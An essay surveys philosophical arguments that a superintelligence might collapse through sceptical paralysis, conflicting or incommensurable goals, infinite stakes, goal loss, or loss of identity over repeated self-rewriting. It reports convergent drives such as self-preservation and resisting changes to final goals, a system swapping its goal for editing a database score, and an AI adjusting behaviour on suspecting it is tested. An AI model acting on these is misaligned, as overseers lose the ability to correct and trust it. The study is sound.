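# Whether a superintelligence could collapse or undermine itself: arguments from the philosophy of mind and metaphysics

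## What it would mean for a superintelligence to collapse

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about the prospect since the 1960s, and most have assumed that such a system, once running, would stay in working order, keep its goals and pursue them with growing success. A few philosophers doubt this. They argue that a highly capable system might reason itself into paralysis, lose its goals, become a different agent as it rewrites its own program, or split into many agents.

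A superintelligence collapses, in the sense used here, when causes within the system make it lose its ability to act, its goals, its identity or its unity. A war, a power failure or an engineer who switches the machine off may also stop it, but these don't count as collapse because they are external causes. The subject matters because many warnings and hopes about superintelligence assume that the system will persist.

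### Agents, goals and coherence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much the same definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. His definition doesn't specify how a superintelligence would be built, so it could be one machine or many. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) defined a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

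Neither definition mentions goals. An agent, by contrast, is a system that represents the world, has goals and acts to achieve them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but expects people to build increasingly agent-like systems anyway because these can replace human labour. Collapse arguments mostly concern superintelligent agents, because only a system with goals can lose them.

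A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A chess-playing agent may also want a faster processor, but only because it would help the agent play chess, so getting the processor is an instrumental goal. Agents revise instrumental goals all the time as they learn.

Coherence is the fit among an agent's beliefs, preferences and actions, at one time and over time. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives an example of how incoherence can harm an agent. Someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Whichever of these cities they are in, they prefer another, so they keep travelling and use up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards.

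The usual model of a fully coherent agent comes from economics. The agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. No utility function fits the traveller, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis.

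Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself and remove them, unless the repair took too many resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more guarded. An agent with inconsistent beliefs will accept a set of bets that guarantees it a loss, but only if somebody offers them. An agent that expects no such offers, or that never bets, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies in place and saves the effort of finding them.

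### The standard picture

Collapse arguments oppose a picture whose oldest part is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Suppose a machine far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Each later version is a successor, whether the earlier system modified itself or built something new.

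Chalmers turned the reasoning into an explicit argument that depends mainly on what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the forty-ninth successor is over a hundred times as capable as the original system. If it fails and the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, capability levels off at about 21 per cent above its starting point and there is no intelligence explosion.

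In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In an endnote, he also sketched an early version of collapse from within, though he did not develop it. He wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would face organisational problems it could not overcome and become mentally unbalanced, much as a firm or a country can be too big.

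In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom called the aims of these tendencies convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue them. Survival is the clearest example. A robot that cares only about chess can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stay on even though it places no value on its own existence.

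The same reasoning leads to goal preservation, in which an agent acts to keep its present final goals from being changed. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a paper on Omohundro's website, describes a proposal to make the chess robot value checkers as well. Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. The robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess next year if nobody interferes, and 500 of chess and 500 of checkers if the change goes through. It has to judge the proposal by its current goal, which gives checkers no value, so it compares 1,000 games of chess with 500 and resists the change. The altered robot would be quite satisfied with its mixed year, but this doesn't affect the decision.

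Bostrom held that goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival. Software can move to a new body or make exact copies of itself, so the survival of any one machine may matter little to it as long as something with the same goal carries on.

Both authors allowed for exceptions to the claim that an agent has reason to keep its goals. An agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises or threats believable, or delete part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify storing it. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. How widely the reason to keep one's goals applies outside these cases is disputed, particularly when an agent cannot be sure of controlling its successors.

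The wider idea of convergent instrumental goals is also disputed. Tarsney formalized it and found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. He also showed that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without already knowing something about the agent's final goals, which limits the claim's usefulness for prediction.

The third part is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Even a highly intelligent agent could, in principle, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be brilliant in this sense without noticing that its goal is silly, or could notice and not care. The thesis therefore removes one quick route to collapse, in which a superintelligence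 recognizes that the goal its makers gave it is trivial and stops. Bostrom added a small qualification, that a mind able to modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it had an urgent desire to be stupid.

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this for intelligence understood as skill in choosing means. They reject it for general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, because a system with that ability would seek rational and ethical coherence and might give up an arbitrary starting goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, who report this objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, reply that many people in history were generally intelligent in this sense and threatened a large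 part of humanity without giving up their goals.

### Defeaters

Chalmers claimed only that an intelligence explosion will happen in the absence of defeaters. He deliberately defined a defeater narrowly, as whatever keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. If the proportionality thesis is false, for instance, that does not count as a defeater, because the systems then lack the capacity. If he had counted anything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, his conclusion would have been close to a tautology.

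Chalmers divided defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters arise when systems lack the motive to use their capacity or have a motive against using it. Humans might decide not to build machines more intelligent than themselves, or might forbid others to. The machines might also decline to build successors, perhaps because their designers made them reluctant or because they are intelligent enough to see that a successor would not serve their interests. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any. He added that believers in an explosion could reply that one machine that greatly values creating better machines may be enough, if it comes first. If it comes later, other machines may be able to restrain it.

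Collapse and defeat overlap, but either can occur without the other. A system that cannot bring itself to act will build no successors, so its paralysis is both a collapse and a defeater. A system that declines to build a successor but carries on with its other work has defeated the explosion without collapsing. If rewriting itself turns a system into a different agent, its identity collapses during the explosion without slowing it.

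### Four kinds of collapse

An imaginary case helps distinguish the kinds of collapse. A group of botanic gardens sets up a superintelligent agent with a single final goal, that the seeds in a certain collection are still alive in a hundred years. Stored seeds slowly die, so the agent has to grow plants from them and harvest fresh seed. It also has to cope with disease and broken freezers. It expects to rewrite itself whenever it finds better methods, to run a copy of itself for each vault, and to spread over machines on several continents, some of which will lose contact with the others for months.

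The standard picture would lead one to expect these plans. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the reasoning for a chess player, which should copy itself if copies mean more chess and improve its algorithms if that means better chess. Distant copies would also protect the seed system against a fire or a flood.

The wording of the goal will matter. "That the seeds are preserved" is an impersonal goal, met no matter who preserves them, whereas "that I preserve the seeds" is self-regarding because it mentions the agent itself.

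*The system cannot act.* In year thirty a fungus appears in one of the vaults. Heat would kill the fungus along with some of the seeds. If the system does nothing, the fungus might destroy all the seeds in the vault or none of them. The system keeps finding new considerations and refining its estimates, and never gives an order. Its goal is still to keep the seeds alive, its program is the same as last year's, and there is only one of it, but the vault is lost. The philosopher Joseph Corabi has argued that doubt or moral conflict could bring a superintelligence to this condition. The system has collapsed when it can no longer turn its goals into any decision, including a decision to wait. Choosing to wait is not in itself a collapse, since an agent may have good reason to do so.

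*The system loses its goals.* Suppose instead that a faulty rewrite in year forty leaves the system aiming at a high number in the inventory database, which it can raise by editing the entry. It acts as promptly as before, and it may well be the same agent, just as people usually remain the same person when they stop caring about something. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a deliberate version, in which a highly intelligent system exchanges its goals for ones that are easier to achieve. A system that cared only about the database from the beginning has not lost its goals, because its makers were wrong about what those goals were.

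*The system is no longer the same agent.* By year ninety, after many rewrites, nothing may remain of the original program, its memories or its ways of reasoning, although every version has passed on the goal and the collection is thriving. If this is no longer the agent that the gardens set up, the impersonal goal is unharmed, but the self-regarding goal has failed completely because the "I" in it is gone. Bostrom imagined populations of software that trade memories and skills so freely that goals would be a better way to identify a continuing agent than bodies or personalities. On that view, the seed system has survived in the respect that matters most. If identity depends on memory or character, it might well not have survived.

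*The system is no longer one agent.* Unity concerns how many agents there are at one time, whereas identity concerns a system at two different times. Suppose that two copies of a system lose contact and each makes its own plan for the last living sample of a rare barley. One intends to sow it now and the other to keep it frozen. They have the same goal and are equally able to act on it, but their plans conflict because they have come to different beliefs about the risks. Good thought it would be "a matter of definition" whether tightly linked machines were one or several. A system may also lose unity without being copied, if its parts begin to pursue plans of their own. What looked like one agent is then at best a composite agent, an agent whose parts are themselves agents or could act as agents.

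It is less clear how to classify a superintelligence that gives up the idea of being a self, a possibility Shanahan (2012) considers. Such a system might drop every self-regarding goal and keep tending the seeds.

One kind of collapse can also cause another. If the copies have agreed that none of them may touch the barley without the consent of all, their disagreement can leave the group unable to act, even though each copy can act on its own. The sample may then die in its freezer.

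## Being unable to act because of doubt or conflicting values

Joseph Corabi, a philosopher at Saint Joseph's University, published two papers in 2017 on how a superintelligence might become unable to act. He attributes the paralysis to doubts that intelligence cannot settle in one paper, and to conflicts among the system's own goals in the other.

### The argument from doubt

Sceptical problems in philosophy start from a possibility that nobody can rule out. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* describes a famous case in which a person might be only a brain in a vat, with a scientist supplying all their experiences. The person can't prove that this is false, because any test they ran could be one more experience supplied by the scientist, and an argument that seems to refute the idea could be another of the scientist's tricks. According to this argument, the person therefore can't be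 confident of anything.

Corabi, in *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism*, argued that worries of this sort could paralyse a superintelligence, and he counted this as a reason for optimism about human survival. His reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence may not help an AI to solve sceptical problems.
2. Humans are able to act in the face of these problems because of idiosyncrasies of their psychology.
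3. A superintelligent AI may lack those idiosyncrasies.
4. A superintelligent AI may therefore become paralysed by sceptical problems in a way that humans are not.

Intelligence seems to give an agent little help in deciding whether it is a brain in a vat. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second, and the vat hypothesis predicts exactly the experiences that a real world would produce. If an agent initially assigns the vat hypothesis a probability of 0.2, no later observation will give it a reason to change that probability.

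The claim about human psychology has a long history. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described doubts that he could not argue away, but which faded once he had dined, played backgammon and talked with his friends. He thought that nature makes people form judgements just as it makes them breathe. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that people who really lived by the most extreme sceptical principles would stop acting and sit in a stupor until they starved. He saw little danger of this, because he thought human nature would always override such principles. Corabi's argument concerns a thinker that may lack such a nature. Shanahan also drew on sceptical doubt of the kind that Descartes made famous, but applied it to the idea of a self.

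Corabi discussed the subject again in a talk, "A Collapsing Superintelligent AI?", at MindFest 2025, a conference on the mind held by Florida Atlantic University. According to a summary by Closer To Truth, a television series that interviewed him there, he thinks human minds get past sceptical challenges because of their evolved psychology. Evolution would explain why this trait is so widespread among humans, since animals that failed to eat because they doubted their food was real would have died without reproducing.

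It also suggests why a machine might have a similar trait. Developers discard or retrain systems that fail to finish their tasks. A superintelligence produced this way would probably have some disposition to keep working, whatever it concluded about the vat.

A self-improving system might later find this disposition in itself and consider removing it as a bias. But it would judge the change by its present goals, as the chess robot did with checkers. Suppose the seed system expects to save 90 per cent of its collection if it keeps the disposition, and foresees that if it deletes the disposition, it will stop giving orders and every seed will die. It then has a strong reason to keep it. However, a system with a final goal of believing and acting only on what it can justify might accept losing the seeds.

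### Deciding under a sceptical hypothesis

Corabi's conclusion also requires the premise that an agent with an unsolved sceptical problem and no helpful quirks cannot act. Decision theory gives a reason to doubt this premise. The vat argument moves from a lack of proof to a lack of confidence, but an agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities and values rather than proof. It can assign a probability to a sceptical hypothesis, just as it can to any other hypothesis.

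In an example with invented numbers, the seed system is deciding whether to heat a vault to kill a fungus. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the vault being real, in which case heating it gains 10. It assigns the remaining 0.2 to the vault being part of a simulation whose operators penalise intervention, in which case heating it loses 50. The expected value of heating the vault is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If doing nothing scores 0 in both cases, the system should not heat the vault.

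Now suppose the operators penalise inaction just as heavily. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −0.2 × 50 = −10, while acting still has an expected value of −2, so the system should heat the vault. Inaction is the better choice only if, when the hypothesis is true, the penalty for acting is much larger than the penalty for doing nothing.

The classic sceptical hypotheses do not favour one option over the other in this way. If the seed system is the machine equivalent of a brain in a vat and there are no seeds, then nothing it does affects any seeds. Acting scores 8 and doing nothing scores 0. Even if the system were 99.9 per cent sure that there were no seeds, acting would score 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which is still more than 0. This kind of doubt lowers the expected value of acting but does not change which option is better.

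The general condition is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability of the sceptical hypothesis, *G* the gain from acting if the world is real, and *L* the amount by which acting is worse than inaction if the hypothesis is true. Acting is better whenever

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

With *p* at 0.2 and *G* at 10, the two sides balance when *L* is 40. If *p* falls to 0.001, they balance when *L* is 9,990. A low probability therefore doesn't protect the agent by itself, because someone can always describe a simulation with harsher penalties. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence demands money and makes a threat so large that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify paying.

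One reply is that every wild hypothesis has an opposite. If one can imagine operators who penalise action, one can also imagine operators who penalise inaction, and an agent without evidence has no reason to think either more likely. If the seed system gives each a probability of 0.1, acting scores 8 − 5 = 3 and doing nothing scores −5. The difference is 8, the same as if the system ignored both simulations.

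This reply is weaker where an agent has evidence that favours one of the pair. An AI system has better grounds than a human for suspecting that it is in a simulation, because developers do test AI systems in simulated settings. The testers might be more alarmed by a rash act than by a missed opportunity. But they would also penalise a system that did no work, and their penalties would vary with the action. Under this suspicion, releasing an untried chemical into every vault might be too risky, while checking a thermometer would not be. The system would be completely paralysed only if every action open to it, however trivial, risked a heavier penalty than inaction.

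A system that stays still because acting scores −2 has only chosen to wait, and it may act later. If the probability of the simulation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, acting scores 9 − 5 = 4, and the system will heat the vault.

Endless investigation would be closer to real paralysis, but the usual theory gives the agent a reason to stop here too. An inquiry is worth making only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. Since no observation counts for or against the vat hypothesis, studying the question further can't improve the decision about the fungus, and seeds die in the meantime.

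### Doubting the probabilities

All these calculations assume the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A more thorough sceptic would ask what justifies the system in assigning any probabilities. It could appeal to its record of past predictions, but that assumes its memory is accurate and that the future will resemble the past. If it defends those assumptions by reasoning, it has to assume that its reasoning is reliable.

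An argument in Hume's *Treatise* makes the problem look even worse. A person who judges something probable should allow for the chance that they have judged badly. Their estimate of that chance is another judgement, which may also be bad, and so on without end. Hume thought that each round of doubt would lower the person's confidence until none was left. If each round multiplied it by 0.9, seven rounds would reduce it from 1 to about 0.48. The multiplication is questionable, because people can underestimate their own reliability as well as overestimate it. Even so, they still have no non-circular defence of their starting probabilities, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously supply one.

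An agent that gave up its probabilities altogether could no longer calculate that acting scores −2 or that doing nothing scores 0. Total doubt would therefore remove its reasons for doing nothing as well as its reasons for acting. It would stop only if it were designed to stop when it couldn't answer a question.

Many designs would keep acting despite doubt. A program that simply maximises expected utility does not check whether its probabilities are justified. For doubt to stop it, the program would need an additional procedure that blocks every action until it finds a justification. Someone would have to build that procedure in, or training would have to produce it. A machine without the quirks that keep humans going would therefore stop only if it also had this unusual procedure.

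Ancient Greek sceptics faced the related objection that a person without beliefs could not act. Sextus Empiricus, whose books are the main record of their views, replied that sceptics follow appearances. They eat when they feel hungry and practise the crafts they have learned, without holding that things really are as they appear. A machine could likewise act on its working probabilities while leaving open whether they are justified.

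A defender of Corabi's argument could answer that a demand for justification might come with intelligence. Developers want systems that reject unsupported claims, and such a system might eventually demand support for its own starting assumptions. That could happen, but since first-year philosophy students can follow the reasoning about the vat, the system would presumably run into trouble long before it became superintelligent, and its developers would notice that it never finished anything. For paralysis to appear only in a superintelligence, the demand for justification would have to stay inactive at every earlier stage.

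### The argument from conflicting goals

Most examples in the literature on superintelligence give the system a single final goal, such as winning at chess. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argued that the truth would probably be less simple, and connected the question with how such a system would reason about morality:

1. There are several reasons to believe that the motivation of a superintelligent AI will be more complicated than most theorists have supposed.
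2. In particular, the AI might adopt various goals, and its moral reasoning bears on which ones.
3. Those goals might conflict.
4. There is therefore a realistic possibility that the AI will be unable to act.

Corabi thought it was too early to conclude firmly whether this would happen, and he presented the argument as a framework for further work.

Whether moral reasoning would give a superintelligence new goals is disputed. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) set out the case for a connection between intelligence and morality: other things being equal, one expects a smarter person to reason better and know more, and this should include morality. Dung cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, although there were exceptions such as the physicist Werner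 Heisenberg. But Dung also held that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and that the current state of AI research gives additional reasons to think so.

A system may know what is right without being moved by it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers four ways this could happen: the system might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but still not act on the result. The paper considers it very likely that a superintelligence would reflect on its instrumental goals, since working out the means to an end is a hallmark of intelligence, but highly uncertain how far it would reflect on its final goals in ordinary circumstances.

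However, a system can have conflicting goals without moral reflection, because its designers can give it several goals from the start. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, described how the planning software in a self-driving car chooses a path by weighing safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. These goals often conflict, but the car still drives. Corabi's argument therefore requires a kind of conflict that ordinary weighing can't resolve.

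### Near ties and options that cannot be ranked

Machines can get stuck on trivial conflicts. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot moving on a grid, where two possible first steps towards its destination are nearly equally good and changing speed carries a small penalty. Each time the robot plans, waiting one more moment looks slightly better than taking either step, so it keeps planning and never moves.

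Suppose a planner loses 3 points by setting off and 1 point for each moment it delays. If it compares only these two figures, it will wait, then face the same comparison at the next moment and wait again. After four moments it has lost more by waiting than it would have lost by setting off at once. A planner that looked further ahead would see that it must lose the 3 points eventually if it is ever to arrive, so waiting only adds to the loss. A competent engineer could fix this design fault, and a superintelligence should be able to fix it in itself. Picking at random between nearly equal options would also help, provided that waiting is not one of them.

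Harder cases arise when neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang used the example of a student who asked the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre whether to join the Free French and fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better. If the two had been exactly equal, a small improvement to one should have tipped the balance, but he would still have had no preference if he had learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight.

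The seed system would face a choice like this if its makers had given it two final goals, to save the rarest wild plants and to save the crops that people may need. Only one freezer still works, and it has room for either the orchids or the barley. Adding one more packet of orchid seed doesn't make the orchids preferable. The problem would remain even if the system could predict every consequence of both choices, because the difficulty is in how the two goals compare.

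According to Wang, current AI agents can't be in this position, because their designers built them as optimisers. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the results. Whatever the weights, each option gets a score, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. If the seed system used this method with a weight of 0.6 on wild plants and 0.4 on crops, it would fill the freezer according to the scores, and the calculation would not include people's reluctance to rank the two.

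Another method, Pareto optimisation, removes any option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest, then lists the options that remain. In a study of liver transplants that Wang discussed, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions of the United States. Some rules reduced deaths and others reduced the differences between regions. The method could not choose among the best of them, so the researchers left that decision to policymakers. A superintelligence that used only this method, and had nobody to give the list to, might stop acting. Adding a line of code that picks an option from the list would let it act again.

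Wang complains that these agents make hard choices without recognising them as hard, which is nearly the opposite of the paralysis Corabi predicts. Wang thinks that even an agent that could recognise a hard choice might have no trouble picking an option arbitrarily, but that it would probably lack the human ability to *resolve* the choice by deliberating until it forms a preference. An agent could resolve a choice this way only if it had the autonomy to modify its own objectives. A superintelligence with that autonomy might escape paralysis by reshaping its goals, but this would bring it closer to another kind of collapse.

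Picking arbitrarily can leave an agent worse off over a series of choices. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B. It starts with A+ and swaps it for B, since B is not worse. Later it swaps B for A, since A is not worse than B, and ends up with A when it could have kept A+. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Without such a rule it may lose out, but it can still act.

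### Uncertainty about which values are right

An agent may also be unsure which moral view is correct. It might treat this like any other uncertainty and give each view a probability. Suppose the seed system gives a probability of 0.6 to the view that only the number of surviving seeds matters, and 0.4 to the view that a guardian must never destroy what it guards. Heating the vault is worth 5 on the first view. It is worth −20 on the second, because it kills some of the seeds. The expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5, so the system should not heat the vault.

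This method's weakness is that moral views don't share a unit of value. Nothing in the rule about guardians shows that breaking it is worth −20 rather than −2. With −2, the total becomes 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and the system should heat the vault after all. An agent that waited to act until it found the correct way to convert values between moral views might never act.

The agent can instead act on whichever view it thinks most likely, which favours heating. It can also rescale the views so that each has the same distance between its best and worst options. Heating then scores +1 on one view and 0 on the other, doing nothing scores the reverse, and the weighted totals are 0.6 for heating and 0.4 for doing nothing. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and an agent might also be unsure. It would then need a method for choosing among methods, and the regress could continue. As with the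 doubts about probability, the regress stops an agent only if the agent insists on finishing it before acting.

The same holds for an agent that doubts whether moral knowledge is possible. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how an artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-like abilities, might proceed. It could provisionally accept that moral facts exist and search for them, or it could look elsewhere for norms to follow.

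*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that agents who are not completely sure what is right are much more likely to tolerate the agency of others than agents who are certain. It compares this with totalitarian politics, which has often rested on a claim to moral certainty. If the conjecture is right, an uncertain superintelligence would interfere less with people and institutions, but it would still act to pursue its goals.

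### Infinite stakes

Bostrom presented a stronger argument for paralysis in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), as a problem for moral theories that add up all the good and bad in the world. Modern cosmology is consistent with an infinite universe containing infinitely many happy and unhappy people. If the universe contains an infinite amount of good, adding a finite amount leaves the total unchanged, just as infinity plus ten is still infinity. Saving a million lives would therefore make the world no better by this measure. If there is also an infinite amount of bad, subtracting it from the good gives no definite total. Bostrom called the result infinitarian paralysis.

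An agent can have this problem without being convinced that the universe is infinite. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.01 to a universe with infinite good and 0.99 to a finite universe in which its action gains 10. The expected value of acting is 0.01 × infinity + 0.99 × 10, which is infinite. The expected value of doing nothing is also infinite. Better science can't remove the problem, because no evidence would lower the probability of an infinite universe to zero.

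Strictly, either the options tie or the comparison between them has no answer, and neither result favours inaction. An agent that breaks ties at random would keep acting, but its actions would no longer depend on its values. The seed system might heat a vault, flood it or leave it alone, and choosing among these at random could be worse for the seeds than doing nothing.

Several remedies exist, and all have drawbacks. One is to compare possible worlds place by place. If heating the vault saves one more tray of seeds and leaves everything else in the universe as it was, the world with the extra tray is better, even though both totals are infinite. The comparison becomes difficult when an action makes infinitely many places better and infinitely many others worse, or changes who will exist.

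Another remedy is to limit utility so that no outcome can score above 1 or below 0. This prevents infinite totals and weakens the threat of a simulation with ever harsher penalties. But an agent already close to the upper limit will care very little about further improvements, even very large ones.

Without some such limit, infinite values could also cause fixation rather than paralysis. If only one course of action had any chance of producing an infinite good, even one in a billion, it would outrank the certainty of any finite good. A superintelligence that reasoned this way might abandon its other projects to pursue that remote chance.

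How much this problem applies to a system depends on its goal. The collection contains a finite number of seeds, so a system that cares only about them doesn't face an infinite sum. The problem arises for agents that care about the total good in the universe. Corabi suggests that a superintelligence may take up moral goals, which makes the problem more relevant because some moral theories would require the system to care about that total.

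### Whether doing nothing avoids the conflict

An agent caught between two values who chooses neither usually still selects an outcome by default. The student who cannot choose between the army and his mother stays at home while he thinks about it. If the seed system gives no order about the one working freezer, both the orchids and the barley will die.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) gives a more alarming example. An artificial agent controls a military drone and, following its moral program, has approved a strike. New information then arrives, and the agent must reconsider. If it never finishes searching for a better action, the drone will carry out the strike, even though the agent has not approved it again in light of the new information. The paper connects this with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no general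 method can do this for every program and input.

Turing's result doesn't prevent designers from setting a time limit. They can have the program stop searching after two seconds and abort the strike, whether or not the search would have finished later. The limit guarantees that the agent will not search forever, but not that its answer will be morally correct. The designers must also decide in advance what should happen when the agent has no answer, which is itself a moral decision.

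*The Irrational Machine* makes a similar point about the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which require a robot to protect humans, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. *The Irrational Machine* notes that a robot standing still may fail all three requirements, because its delay can allow harm to a human, resembles refusing an order to proceed, and wastes energy.

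Some moral rules treat inaction differently from action. A rule against destroying seeds, with no rule against letting them die, permits the seed system to do nothing while the fungus spreads. The system may then wait for years, but it will be following a rule that it has understood and applied. The conflict is worse if the system also has an absolute rule against letting seeds die. If every remedy, including heating the vault, kills some seeds, the system will break one rule by acting and the other by waiting, so it has no permitted option.

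What the system does next depends on how its program handles an empty list of options. It might report an error and stop, which would be a real case of the paralysis Corabi described. It might instead rank the violations and commit the smaller one, as people often do when they have made two promises and can keep only one. A superintelligence that foresaw such cases would have a reason to rank the violations in advance, as long as its rules allowed it to.

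## Whether a mind survives rewriting itself many times

A superintelligence that foresaw a deadlock in its rules could rewrite them, and it would probably also rewrite much else to become more capable. Whether the seed system in year ninety is still the agent that the gardens set up depends on what makes something the same agent over time.

"The same" can mean exactly alike (qualitatively identical) or one and the same thing (numerically identical). Two new freezers of one model are qualitatively identical, but they are numerically two. If somebody repaints one of them, it looks different but is numerically the same freezer. Other changes end a thing and leave something else in its place. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example of each kind of change. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly is still the same organism. An artist who repaints a self-portrait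 as a portrait of his father has destroyed one painting and made another, although the two portraits look more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly.

Philosophers call the rules for telling such cases apart identity criteria. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) looks for criteria that suit AI, but the best-known criteria concern persons. Parfit wrote that, on the simplest view, a person must be self-conscious and aware of its own continued existence. An artificial agent might have goals without this awareness, so some arguments about persons apply to it only with an extra premise.

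### Memory

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) explained personal identity through memory. *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* (Coseru, 2024) cites his thesis that a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts. Locke inferred that someone who does not remember a crime did not commit it. By this standard, if the seed system deletes its memories of year twenty to save storage, it is no longer the agent that ran the vaults that year.

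Parfit thought this clearly false as an account of people, who forget most of what they do. He couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning. He revised the account to require only an overlapping chain of memories. If the system in year twenty-one remembers year twenty, the system in year twenty-two remembers year twenty-one, and so on, the chain connects year twenty to year ninety even though the oldest memories are gone.

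The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler had another objection, that the account is circular. A person remembers an experience only if the experience was theirs, so one has to know who had it before one can call it a memory. *What Matters in Survival* (Savage, 2023) describes the usual reply, from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, which replaces memories with quasi-memories. A quasi-memory seems just like a memory to whoever has it, but the original experience may have been someone else's, so a chain of quasi-memories does not presuppose identity.

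It is less clear whether a stored record is a memory at all. Parfit imagined a climber who is knocked out in a fall. His companion later tells him what he shouted just before he fell. Years later, the climber seems to remember the shout, but he doesn't really, because the seeming memory comes from his companion's story. A new version of the seed system that learns about the fungus by reading a log might be in the same position. However, reading stored files may be how a machine normally remembers, and Parfit in any case preferred versions of his view that allow unusual causes.

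*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) holds that to remain "the same someone", an AI assistant would need a lasting representation of its commitments, constraints and role that governs what it does. If the seed system promised in year thirty never to use heat again, a later version that can look up the promise in a log but does not treat it as binding would fail this requirement.

### Continuity and connectedness

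Memory is one link between a mind at two times. Parfit also counted the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the persistence of a belief, desire or character trait. Two minds at different times are psychologically connected when such direct links hold between them. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when there are enough links. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

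Parfit suggested, as a rough test, that "enough" means at least half the number of direct connections that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Machines have no such typical day, so suppose the seed system starts with a million direct connections and half that number is enough. Each rewrite keeps a random 90 per cent of the system's connections and replaces the rest.

| Rewrites | Original connections left | Share of the original | Share kept from the version just before |
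|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | about 531,000 | 53% | 90% |
| 7 | about 478,000 | 48% | 90% |
| 50 | about 5,150 | 0.5% | 90% |

If each rewrite keeps 90 per cent of the previous version, only 48 per cent of the original is left after seven rewrites, so the system is no longer strongly connected to it. After fifty, less than 1 per cent is left. Yet every version is strongly connected to the one before it, so the fiftieth is fully continuous with the original. Smaller changes only delay the loss. If each rewrite kept 99 per cent, the share would fall below half at the sixty-ninth rewrite, which a system that rewrote itself every hour would reach in less than three days.

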